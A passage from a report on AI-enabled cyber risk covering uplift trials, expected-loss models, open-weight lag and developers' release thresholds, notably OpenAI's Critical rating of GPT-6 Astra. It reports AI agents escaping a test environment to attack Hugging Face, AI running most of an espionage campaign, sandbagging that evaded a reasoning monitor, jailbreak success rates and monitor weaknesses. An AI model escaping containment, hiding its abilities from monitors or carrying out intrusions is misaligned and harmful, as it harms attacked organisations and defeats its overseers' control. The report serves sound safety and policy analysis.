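RAND's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had failed almost all of the harder ones after eight hours with a chatbot. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened a little when a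 process stopped responding.

The models were newer than those in the trial, and they could now run commands themselves. Running the older models in Claude Code would show how much each change contributed. When an agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill matters less, so a novice's uplift comes close to the agent's own capability. Autonomous tests are then a better substitute for human trials than they were when people used models as chatbots.

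But the retest had no novice participants. The researchers knew what a successful attack looked like and could tell when a process had hung. In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. An attacker could benefit in the same way from a system that its owner had only partly repaired, but the earlier progress makes the low cost a less exact measure of what an agent would spend on an untouched target.

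A better trial would compare people alone, people with a model and the model alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers the last two. Participants used an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest, while autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges. Comparing these two groups can show whether a person adds anything to what the agent can do.

Researchers can also recruit fewer participants by using a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the model. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people matter less. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study how language models affect developers' ability to repair flaws, and its target of 60 participants is enough to detect a medium-sized effect. With this design, however, participants may carry what they learn from the model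 into the tasks they do without it.

Competitions provide larger samples but weaker evidence about causes. NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the security training company Hack The Box, had 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. The top AI-assisted teams solved 27% of challenges and the top human-only teams solved 16%, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 46% of those without.

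The most skilled NeuroGrid teams gained most, with up to 4.1 times the output, while less-skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial found weak evidence of the opposite. Skilled teams may be better at directing agents and noticing their mistakes, whereas RAND's novices gained most on an easy chain where basic help was enough. But NeuroGrid teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that chose to use it. Neither result is firm enough to show which attackers gain most.

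### Help with fraud

Many online crimes depend on deceiving people, and a hacking test provides little evidence about them. AISI worked with law enforcement and policy experts to develop a separate evaluation method for these crimes. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three scenarios, including romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to love someone to get their money.

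Each test is a series of requests, because a real fraud has many steps and a criminal can ask for help with one at a time. A request for a friendly message to a lonely person looks harmless until the user asks how to move the money. AISI ran 20,000 evaluations across 14 models. It found that text-based models gave little practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with safeguards, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026).

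AISI cautions that determined users could still exploit weak safeguards or hide their intent across several messages. It also tested only text, while many new frauds use generated voices, images or video.

Losses are also hard to estimate from this result because an experienced fraudster may learn nothing from a model and still use it to hold hundreds of conversations at once. Tests of how useful the model's advice is would miss that benefit. Estimating it would require comparing how many victims a fraudster can reach with and without the model.

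### Turning scores into expected losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, propose a way to combine these separate effects. They calculate the expected annual damage from one type of attack as follows:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, each for a different combination of attacker, method and target. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK. They first used threat intelligence, past incidents and expert review to estimate the damage attackers would do with little or no AI. They then estimated how AI would change each of the four factors.

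One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack by a group in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the best state agencies. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without AI the group has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, a 50% chance of then reaching the important machines, and a 40% chance of encrypting them before someone intervenes. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of success of 4%. If AI raises the first two chances to 30% and 60% but does not affect the last, the overall chance becomes 7.2%.

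| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 4% | 7.2% | 1.8 times |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 times |
| Expected annual damage | $80 million | $285 million | 3.6 times |

The expected damage more than triples, although no single factor doubles. Even if AI had left the chance of success at 4%, the other three changes would have doubled the expected damage. Cyber capability tests mostly provide evidence about the chance of success, so they could miss a large part of the increase.

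Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to connect the factors to test results. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. They asked experts to estimate each factor assuming that attackers had a model that performed at a given level on a benchmark. Repeating the question for easier and harder tasks produces a table that links scores to risk, so analysts can look up a new model's score without asking the experts again.

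Experts also gave a range for each estimate. Murray and colleagues combined the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a possible value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats the process many times. The results formed a distribution of possible damage for each expert, and they merged these distributions.

These ranges widen quickly when combined. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that each of the four changes in the ransomware example lies between half and twice the central estimate. If the four errors are independent, the 90% range for the overall change is about 0.9 to 14 times, which includes the possibility that AI makes no difference. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the expert overestimates AI in general, the range becomes 0.2 to 57 times.

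In the published models, the best AI systems at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to solve every task in the two benchmarks would increase it much further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones in the models, or vice versa.

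Once models saturate both benchmarks, analysts would need to ask the experts again using harder tests.

### What a Bayesian network adds

Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can give the wrong answer when the same condition affects several steps. Suppose half of companies are well defended and half are poorly defended. An attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a well-defended company and, once inside, a 10% chance of taking over the network. At a poorly defended company, both chances are 50%.

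The average chance of success at each step is 30%, and multiplying the two averages gives 9%. But the real success rate is 1% at well-defended companies and 25% at poorly defended ones, for an average of 13%. Multiplying the averages misses almost a third of the successful attacks because attackers who get in have usually found a poorly defended company.

A Bayesian network deals with this by recording which quantities depend on which others. In this example, one node represents the quality of the defences and is linked to both steps of the attack. Analysts can also reason backwards from an outcome. If they learn that an attacker got into a company, the chance that the company has poor defences rises from 50% to 83%, and the estimated chance that the attacker will take over the network rises from 30% to 43%.

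Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine different kinds of evidence, show uncertainty and change as new information arrives. A benchmark score might inform one node, a human trial another and police records a third. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, where AI affects both how convincing messages are and how many attackers can send.

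Experts still have to supply the missing numbers. The network needs a probability for every combination of linked conditions, so experts usually have to estimate more probabilities for a more realistic network.

### How far to trust the experts

Expert judgement is the weakest part of the method. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values.

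The human experts differed most over quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, partly because an estimate of how many new criminals AI will attract has no upper limit, while a probability can't exceed 100%. The experts also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

The language models simulating experts gave probability estimates close to people's, but their estimates for quantities were often lower. The gap in estimated total risk grew with task difficulty. The models' estimates also showed less uncertainty than people's, especially at high levels of AI capability. Such high confidence about abilities that nobody has yet seen criminals use is a reason to be careful with the models' estimates, although these differences don't prove that the human estimates were better. Where the two sets of estimates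 agree, the agreement is only weak confirmation because the models were trained on people's writing.

Even a well-informed estimate can quickly prove wrong. An expert who saw only the RAND trial would have given a novice almost no chance on the harder attack chains, but Claude Code solved all of them a few months later. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy also failed.

Murray and colleagues accept that their estimates are very uncertain and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They defend publishing them because experts can then see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one calls a risk "moderate" and another "serious". They also argue that the usual alternative, adding safeguards when a test score crosses a threshold, has a worse flaw, because a developer that hasn't measured the risk can't tell how much the safeguards reduced it or whether they are enough. Nuclear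 power and aviation moved from describing risk in words to estimating it in numbers for similar reasons.

This is a good defence of using the models to compare options. If an analyst overestimates the damage from each ransomware attack by the same factor with and without AI, the error disappears from the comparison. The defence works less well for deciding whether total risk is acceptable, because the error carries through to the total. Analysts could improve the estimates by checking the no-AI figures against insurance claims and police data. They could also ask the experts to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known, then give more weight to the estimates of those who forecast well.

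### Evidence from real attacks

Two cases that Anthropic investigated show how AI can affect different parts of the calculation. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Without AI, this person might not have been able to carry out the attacks.

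In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The targets included government agencies and technology companies. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. It found flaws, moved through networks and extracted data with little human oversight.

A state-sponsored group can usually attack such targets without AI, so AI may have helped mainly by letting it run more attacks. If people had to do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle conduct five to ten times as many operations. The increase would be smaller if the tasks left to people took longer than average, or if choosing targets and reading stolen documents became the bottleneck.

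The campaign also shows that fully autonomous tests can miss what AI can do when people handle the remaining work. No public model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, five months after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, so it would have been a mistake to treat the earlier failures as evidence of safety. The real targets may also have been easier than the simulated network, since attackers can choose whom to attack and move on when they fail.

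Neither case shows how common such attacks are. Anthropic can investigate misuse of its own services, but no developer can monitor attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The number of publicly reported cases is therefore a minimum, and may be a shrinking share of all attacks.

### Evidence from defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, which lowers the chance that attacks succeed. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise, held in or shortly before July 2026, in which staff used several models to look for mistakes in a copy of the institute's cloud system. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

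One of the team's three approaches was to have a coding agent review the source code. This was easy to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, which made this the most labour-intensive approach.

In the other two approaches, a model tested the running system, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. Both approaches uncovered a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has fixed the problem.

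The exercise also gave some evidence about detection, which most cyber ranges leave out. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An estimate of how often defenders stop an AI attacker therefore depends partly on which products they use and whether anyone acts on the alerts.

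AISI did not run a comparison team without AI, so the exercise shows that models can find important flaws but doesn't measure uplift. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the UK government's technology department, describes a similar but larger pilot in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that teams held a series of hackathons to search public government code for vulnerabilities. According to Witts (2026) in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that models were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover.

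Models may also help less experienced defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little direct experience of detecting intrusions in network data became significantly better at it when working with a language model.

These benefits may not cancel out the help AI gives attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must protect against every route, and that unreliable AI tools are hard to trust in important systems. Early expert polling suggests that AI may favour attackers in the short term. But defenders can give a model their source code and internal access, and can start before attackers have an equally capable model. How much they can repair depends on how long that head start lasts.

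### How long restrictions delay wider access

A developer can restrict a closed model to approved users, monitor it or withdraw it. These controls stop mattering for a given ability once someone releases an open-weight model that has it. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay for two leading open models:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
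| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months overall, based on the best open model on each type of test. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best open model can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as those the best closed model can handle.

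AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The range results also don't show why a model fails. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, either because the next step was too difficult or because it could not keep a long attack organised. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so attackers who make that effort might shorten the lag.

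### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it together before the company published the model's weights. The table combines their results, published by NIST, with a detail on GLM-5.2 from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
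| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also raised the open-weight score on ExploitBench from 24% to 32% and completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks or developing exploits. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so others can now run the model on their own machines.

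The estimated lag depends on the result used. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had reached, which suggests a lag of about five months. Judged by the first completed run, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview. But that estimate rests on one success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to 45%.

The exploit results suggest a longer lag, because Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution while the leading models did so on about half of the flaws. An attacker who needed to build a new browser exploit would have gained much less from Kimi K3 than one attacking a small company with known weaknesses. The lag therefore differs between kinds of attack, and an average over many tasks can hide the lag for the kind that matters most.

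### The cost of each attempt

Attackers may prefer a weaker model if it is much cheaper. AISI compared advertised prices for 100 million tokens on a cyber range:

| Model | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

With $1,000, an attacker could pay for about 11 full runs of Opus 4.6 or 840 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For attacks within the cheaper model's ability, the lower price could greatly increase the number of attempts. But more attempts help little on a network where the model always gets stuck at the same step. Actual prices may differ, since AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services.

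Not every open model is cheap, either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* predicted that Kimi K3 would cost much more than other open models.

### Applying the lag to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one with similar cyber ability would appear between early January and early April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the same lag gives mid-March to mid-June. If the lag returned to its longer 2025 length, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would extend to early July. These dates all fit the NCSC's expectation that open models will catch up during 2027.

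The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since made another large jump. But attackers do not have to wait for an open model if they can get past a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights. The lag is best understood as the longest that restrictions on a closed model can keep its abilities from attackers in general.

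Restrictions on open models would also affect defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder.

In the hypothetical ransomware example, AI adds $205 million a year to expected damage, so keeping that AI capability from every attacker for 4 to 7 months would avoid about $70 million to $120 million. The total would be higher if defenders used the time to repair systems, because those repairs would keep preventing attacks after the open model was released.

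## How developers decide on release and restrictions

Many large developers rely on capability thresholds because estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to determine whether a model is safe to release. The developer describes a level of ability in advance and commits to specific protections for any model that reaches it. It then tests each new model and judges whether it has reached that level.

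The timing of protections can depend on how the developer treats uncertainty about whether a model has reached the threshold. If protections apply only after tests prove that it has, poor testing delays them. Poor testing instead leads to earlier protections when the rule is to apply them unless the developer can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. This second rule is safer, but it can delay the release of a model that turns out to be less capable than feared.

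### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

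A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

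OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High capability level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because the model could cause serious harm while OpenAI is still training or testing it. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026 and rated one Critical seven months later.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra |
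|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work that lacked stricter controls |
| 1 September | Rated the model Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing it, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI made its August decision quickly, with a few days of new test results and some expert assessments, and announced it the next day. It added protections without waiting for proof.

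By September, OpenAI also had the ExploitBench results, on old and newer flaws, and the results of expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI says it based the rating on all the evidence together. The expert-led tests fit the first Critical condition best, because the model had to find unknown flaws in hardened products without research ideas from a person.

Further evidence came from Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 challenges, all but one of which involve zero-days. The challenges use software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems, including programs that run code, read files or filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. The results also show where OpenAI should strengthen the first layer of containment around its models, though OpenAI says its security does not depend on that layer alone.

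The system card gives no numerical threshold for cyber, though it gives "indicative thresholds" for biology, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, which is roughly what a strong expert scores. Readers can therefore see which results OpenAI considered, but not how much weaker they would have had to be for the model to stay at High.

### What OpenAI delayed and added

In August, OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model's weights.

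Before release, OpenAI had to guard against a criminal using the model to attack someone and against the model attacking someone without being asked. It considered three catastrophic scenarios in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

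The protections against criminals work in layers:

1. Training makes the model refuse harmful requests.
2. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picks out conversations about hacking and passes them to a slower model, which can block a reply.
3. For some higher-risk uses, another system watches the model's internal activity and pauses a reply that looks likely to become harmful.
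4. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse, and it gives riskier accounts a version of the model that refuses more.

OpenAI needs several layers of safeguards because refusals can fail. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in the cyber jailbreak test, which were designed to defeat its predecessors. At that rate, someone who tried five such prompts would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one past the model, if each attempt were independent. The other layers should catch many of the prompts that get through, and bans limit how often a user can try.

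Another monitor guards against the model acting on its own by reading its reasoning and actions, and it can stop a task. The monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor reacts. When a developer's software sends requests that OpenAI can't link into one conversation, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work.

Four private security firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The search had the advantage of access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard rules. The firms' failure is therefore only moderate evidence that outsiders can't get past the safeguards, especially given AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks.

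OpenAI's staff summarised this work in an internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card gives a public summary but leaves out details that might help attackers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first warning. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that only a limited group of vetted organisations received the model at first. Paying ChatGPT users had also expected access, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout". According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the standard version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but it blocked exploit creation.

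### Fuller access for defenders

Defenders often need the same abilities as attackers. A company that finds a possible flaw may want to build an exploit to learn whether the flaw is dangerous, and a model that refuses to build one can't help with that. By August, the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

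Restricted access programmes try to solve this by checking who the user is. OpenAI split its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer systems that screen cyber requests. The model itself still refused some requests, such as testing the defences of a live system. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM among the partners.

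For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often each model completed two kinds of security work:

| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove a flaw is real | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
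| | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Standard users get almost none of the help with exploits that approved users get from the same model. But Daybreak Blue does not lift every restriction, and GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced and sometimes inappropriate cyber work.

Under this arrangement, much of the risk depends on who is using an account rather than on what they request. An attacker who steals an approved defender's login would get the 92% version, so OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. It also continues to monitor approved users. The approval process may still exclude people who need help urgently. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's responders could not use leading closed models to investigate. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *OpenAI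 has paused work on its Astra AI model*, that Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It would do so only for organisations that OpenAI approved before or during an attack.

### Stricter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, about eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token. OpenAI rated both Critical for cyber. It had first applied that rating to its most expensive model, and had rated the original GPT-6 Sol, released in September, only High.

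OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers both models on launch day but tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. Infobae reports that OpenAI admits this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI also made fuller access harder to get. At launch, it planned to reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only for the smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red, according to system card passages quoted by thezvi.

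Greater capability is one reason for the tighter limits, though the evidence that capability increased is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor at exploiting recent known flaws, but Irregular's tests showed no clear improvement. The other reason is that both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI changed which requests they refuse. Restrictions can therefore tighten even when capability has hardly changed, because weaker safeguards leave more of it open to misuse.

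Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on defenders. A security researcher who upgraded from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could get less help from the newer model even though it is more capable. OpenAI could show how much help defenders lose by publishing completion rates for both models on the same permitted tasks, with standard access and with each Daybreak tier.

The threshold did not guide these changes, since both Astra models were already at Critical, the top level. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a level above it. Otherwise, a future model could become far more dangerous without triggering any new commitment, much as a model can improve without scoring noticeably higher on a saturated test.

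### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Other developers' rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a "critical capability level" for cyber, which a model reaches if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests, and if a model scores above an "alert threshold", it assesses the model more closely and makes preparations.

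Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold is a warning and does not automatically block release. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in 2025, but the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind sped up work on protections and kept the model available.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left more to discretion. In the May 2025 version, since replaced, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation but set no cyber threshold that would trigger specific protections. It committed to testing and suggested limited access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber skills.

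In 2026 Anthropic used that kind of restriction for Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that spring with safeguards. The developers gave access to very different groups of users even though the two models' scores on AISI's expert-level tasks were too close to rank and both models had completed The Last Ones in some runs.

The two companies' decisions could both be reasonable, since a developer with strong safeguards might release a model that a developer with weaker ones would hold back. Mythos Preview also did better on some of AISI's later network tests. But to judge whether those reasons justified the difference, outsiders would need comparable tests of both companies' safeguards, which capability scores don't measure.

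The rules also differ in when they take effect. Suppose each company has an unreleased model that probably, but not certainly, can break into hardened software. Under its approach to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would apply controls during development because of that uncertainty alone. Google DeepMind's alert would lead to further assessment before the company decided whether the model had reached the critical level. Anthropic's 2025 policy would require testing, after which the company could choose whether to limit access.

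### Vague terms and fixed scores

Critics say the thresholds depend on words the companies leave undefined. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI does not specify how many or what counts as hardened. Another company could reasonably rate the model High after seeing that OpenAI recorded two successful attacks and Irregular recorded none on fully hardened targets.

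People can also use the phrase "material uplift" without agreeing on what counts as material. Whether the 18-point gain among novices in RAND's trial is material depends on how many novices would attempt such an attack and how much harm each could do. Two people who accept the 18-point figure could therefore disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

A fixed score would remove some of this vagueness but introduce errors. A rule that rated any model Critical at 90% on ExploitBench would have given GPT-6 Astra that rating partly because the model had memorized old flaws. A rule that required success on Irregular's fully hardened targets for a Critical rating would have left the same model at High, despite its attacks on hardened products in OpenAI's own tests. Fixed scores also become obsolete. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to assess High cyber capability because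 models had saturated them.

This is a good argument for using judgement, which led to the more cautious rating for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't justify leaving every term undefined. A developer could say before testing how many products a model must break into, which protections those products must have, and how much help the model may receive. It could also publish indicative scores for cyber, as OpenAI does for biology, and explain any departure from them. Readers could then dispute a specific step in the reasoning.

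### Developers judging their own models

A developer that delays a model loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, yet it chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Outside testing reduces this conflict of interest. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included Irregular's results in the system card even though they complicated its own conclusion, and AISI tested the model separately.

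But outside testers can only advise, and they may not see enough to advise well. AISI had limited time to study whether people can monitor GPT-6 Astra, and could not complete the tests that involved agents. It hoped to use summaries of the model's reasoning for monitoring, but these were missing for up to 80% of the material in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release began and two weeks after the GPT-6.2 system card. The safeguards were off in those tests, so the results can't show whether OpenAI was right to call the safeguards sufficient.

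A model may mislead testers by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

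The experiment shows that the models can hide their skills when instructed to. It is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra hid its cyber skills, and its high cyber scores make that less of a concern for this decision. The danger is greater for a later model that scores just below a threshold. thezvi already suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of holding back in biology tests, though weak or inconsistent results could have other causes. Developers can partly guard against models holding back by comparing test scores with what the model achieves in ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested for dangerous abilities.

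### Rules that companies can rewrite

A company can also change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

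Google DeepMind has also changed its cyber threshold. The February 2025 version referred to cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The September version refers more broadly to additional harm on a severe scale. The new wording covers harms that a cost estimate might miss, such as an increase in the number of attackers. But it is harder to test, because evaluators can try to measure a tenfold fall in cost but have no agreed figure for severe harm.

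Developers need to revise their rules because tests saturate and new kinds of risk appear. A rule written in 2023, for example, would be a poor guide to a model that attacks real companies during a test. Revisions would be easier to trust if developers checked any model they had already begun testing against the old rule and published what that rule would have required. Developers could still change their policies, but people would see when a change had made a release easier. Laws can go further by making some commitments binding.

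### Pauses prompted by incidents

OpenAI's other major interruptions in the summer of 2026 began with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the two-week pause that followed covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had taken no part in the attack. The company strengthened containment and raised its standards for the models' behaviour, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

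OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted the main run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, the day it rated Astra Critical.

These pauses dealt with a problem that the threshold had not caught. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Engadget. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, which is below Critical, the level at which its framework requires the strictest controls during development. A model below Critical could still cause serious trouble. It needed enough skill to escape a flawed test environment, a difficult task that gave it a reason to try, and hours or days without anyone stopping it. Capability scores measure the skill but not the other two conditions.

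The two kinds of decision partly overlap. Engadget suggests that the attack may have influenced the August pause on Astra, which came a few weeks later. OpenAI might have responded less strictly to the test results if its agents had not just attacked another company. The new controls overlapped too, since isolation and monitoring protect against both misuse and a model that acts on its own.

A score gives warning before anyone is harmed. An incident is stronger evidence that something is wrong, but it comes too late for the first victim, and developers won't pause over an incident that nobody notices. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had got into Hugging Face. Developers could use both signals by setting thresholds for failures of control as well as for capability. For example, a company might commit to stopping a type of training whenever an agent reaches an outside system without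 permission, even if the agent does no damage. Under that commitment, the company would resume only after repeating the same test and confirming that the route is closed.

OpenAI's announcement of the restart lists the kinds of control it added but gives no measurable standard that the training environment had to meet. The same is true of the release, and in both cases OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough.

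## How governments and defenders act on the results

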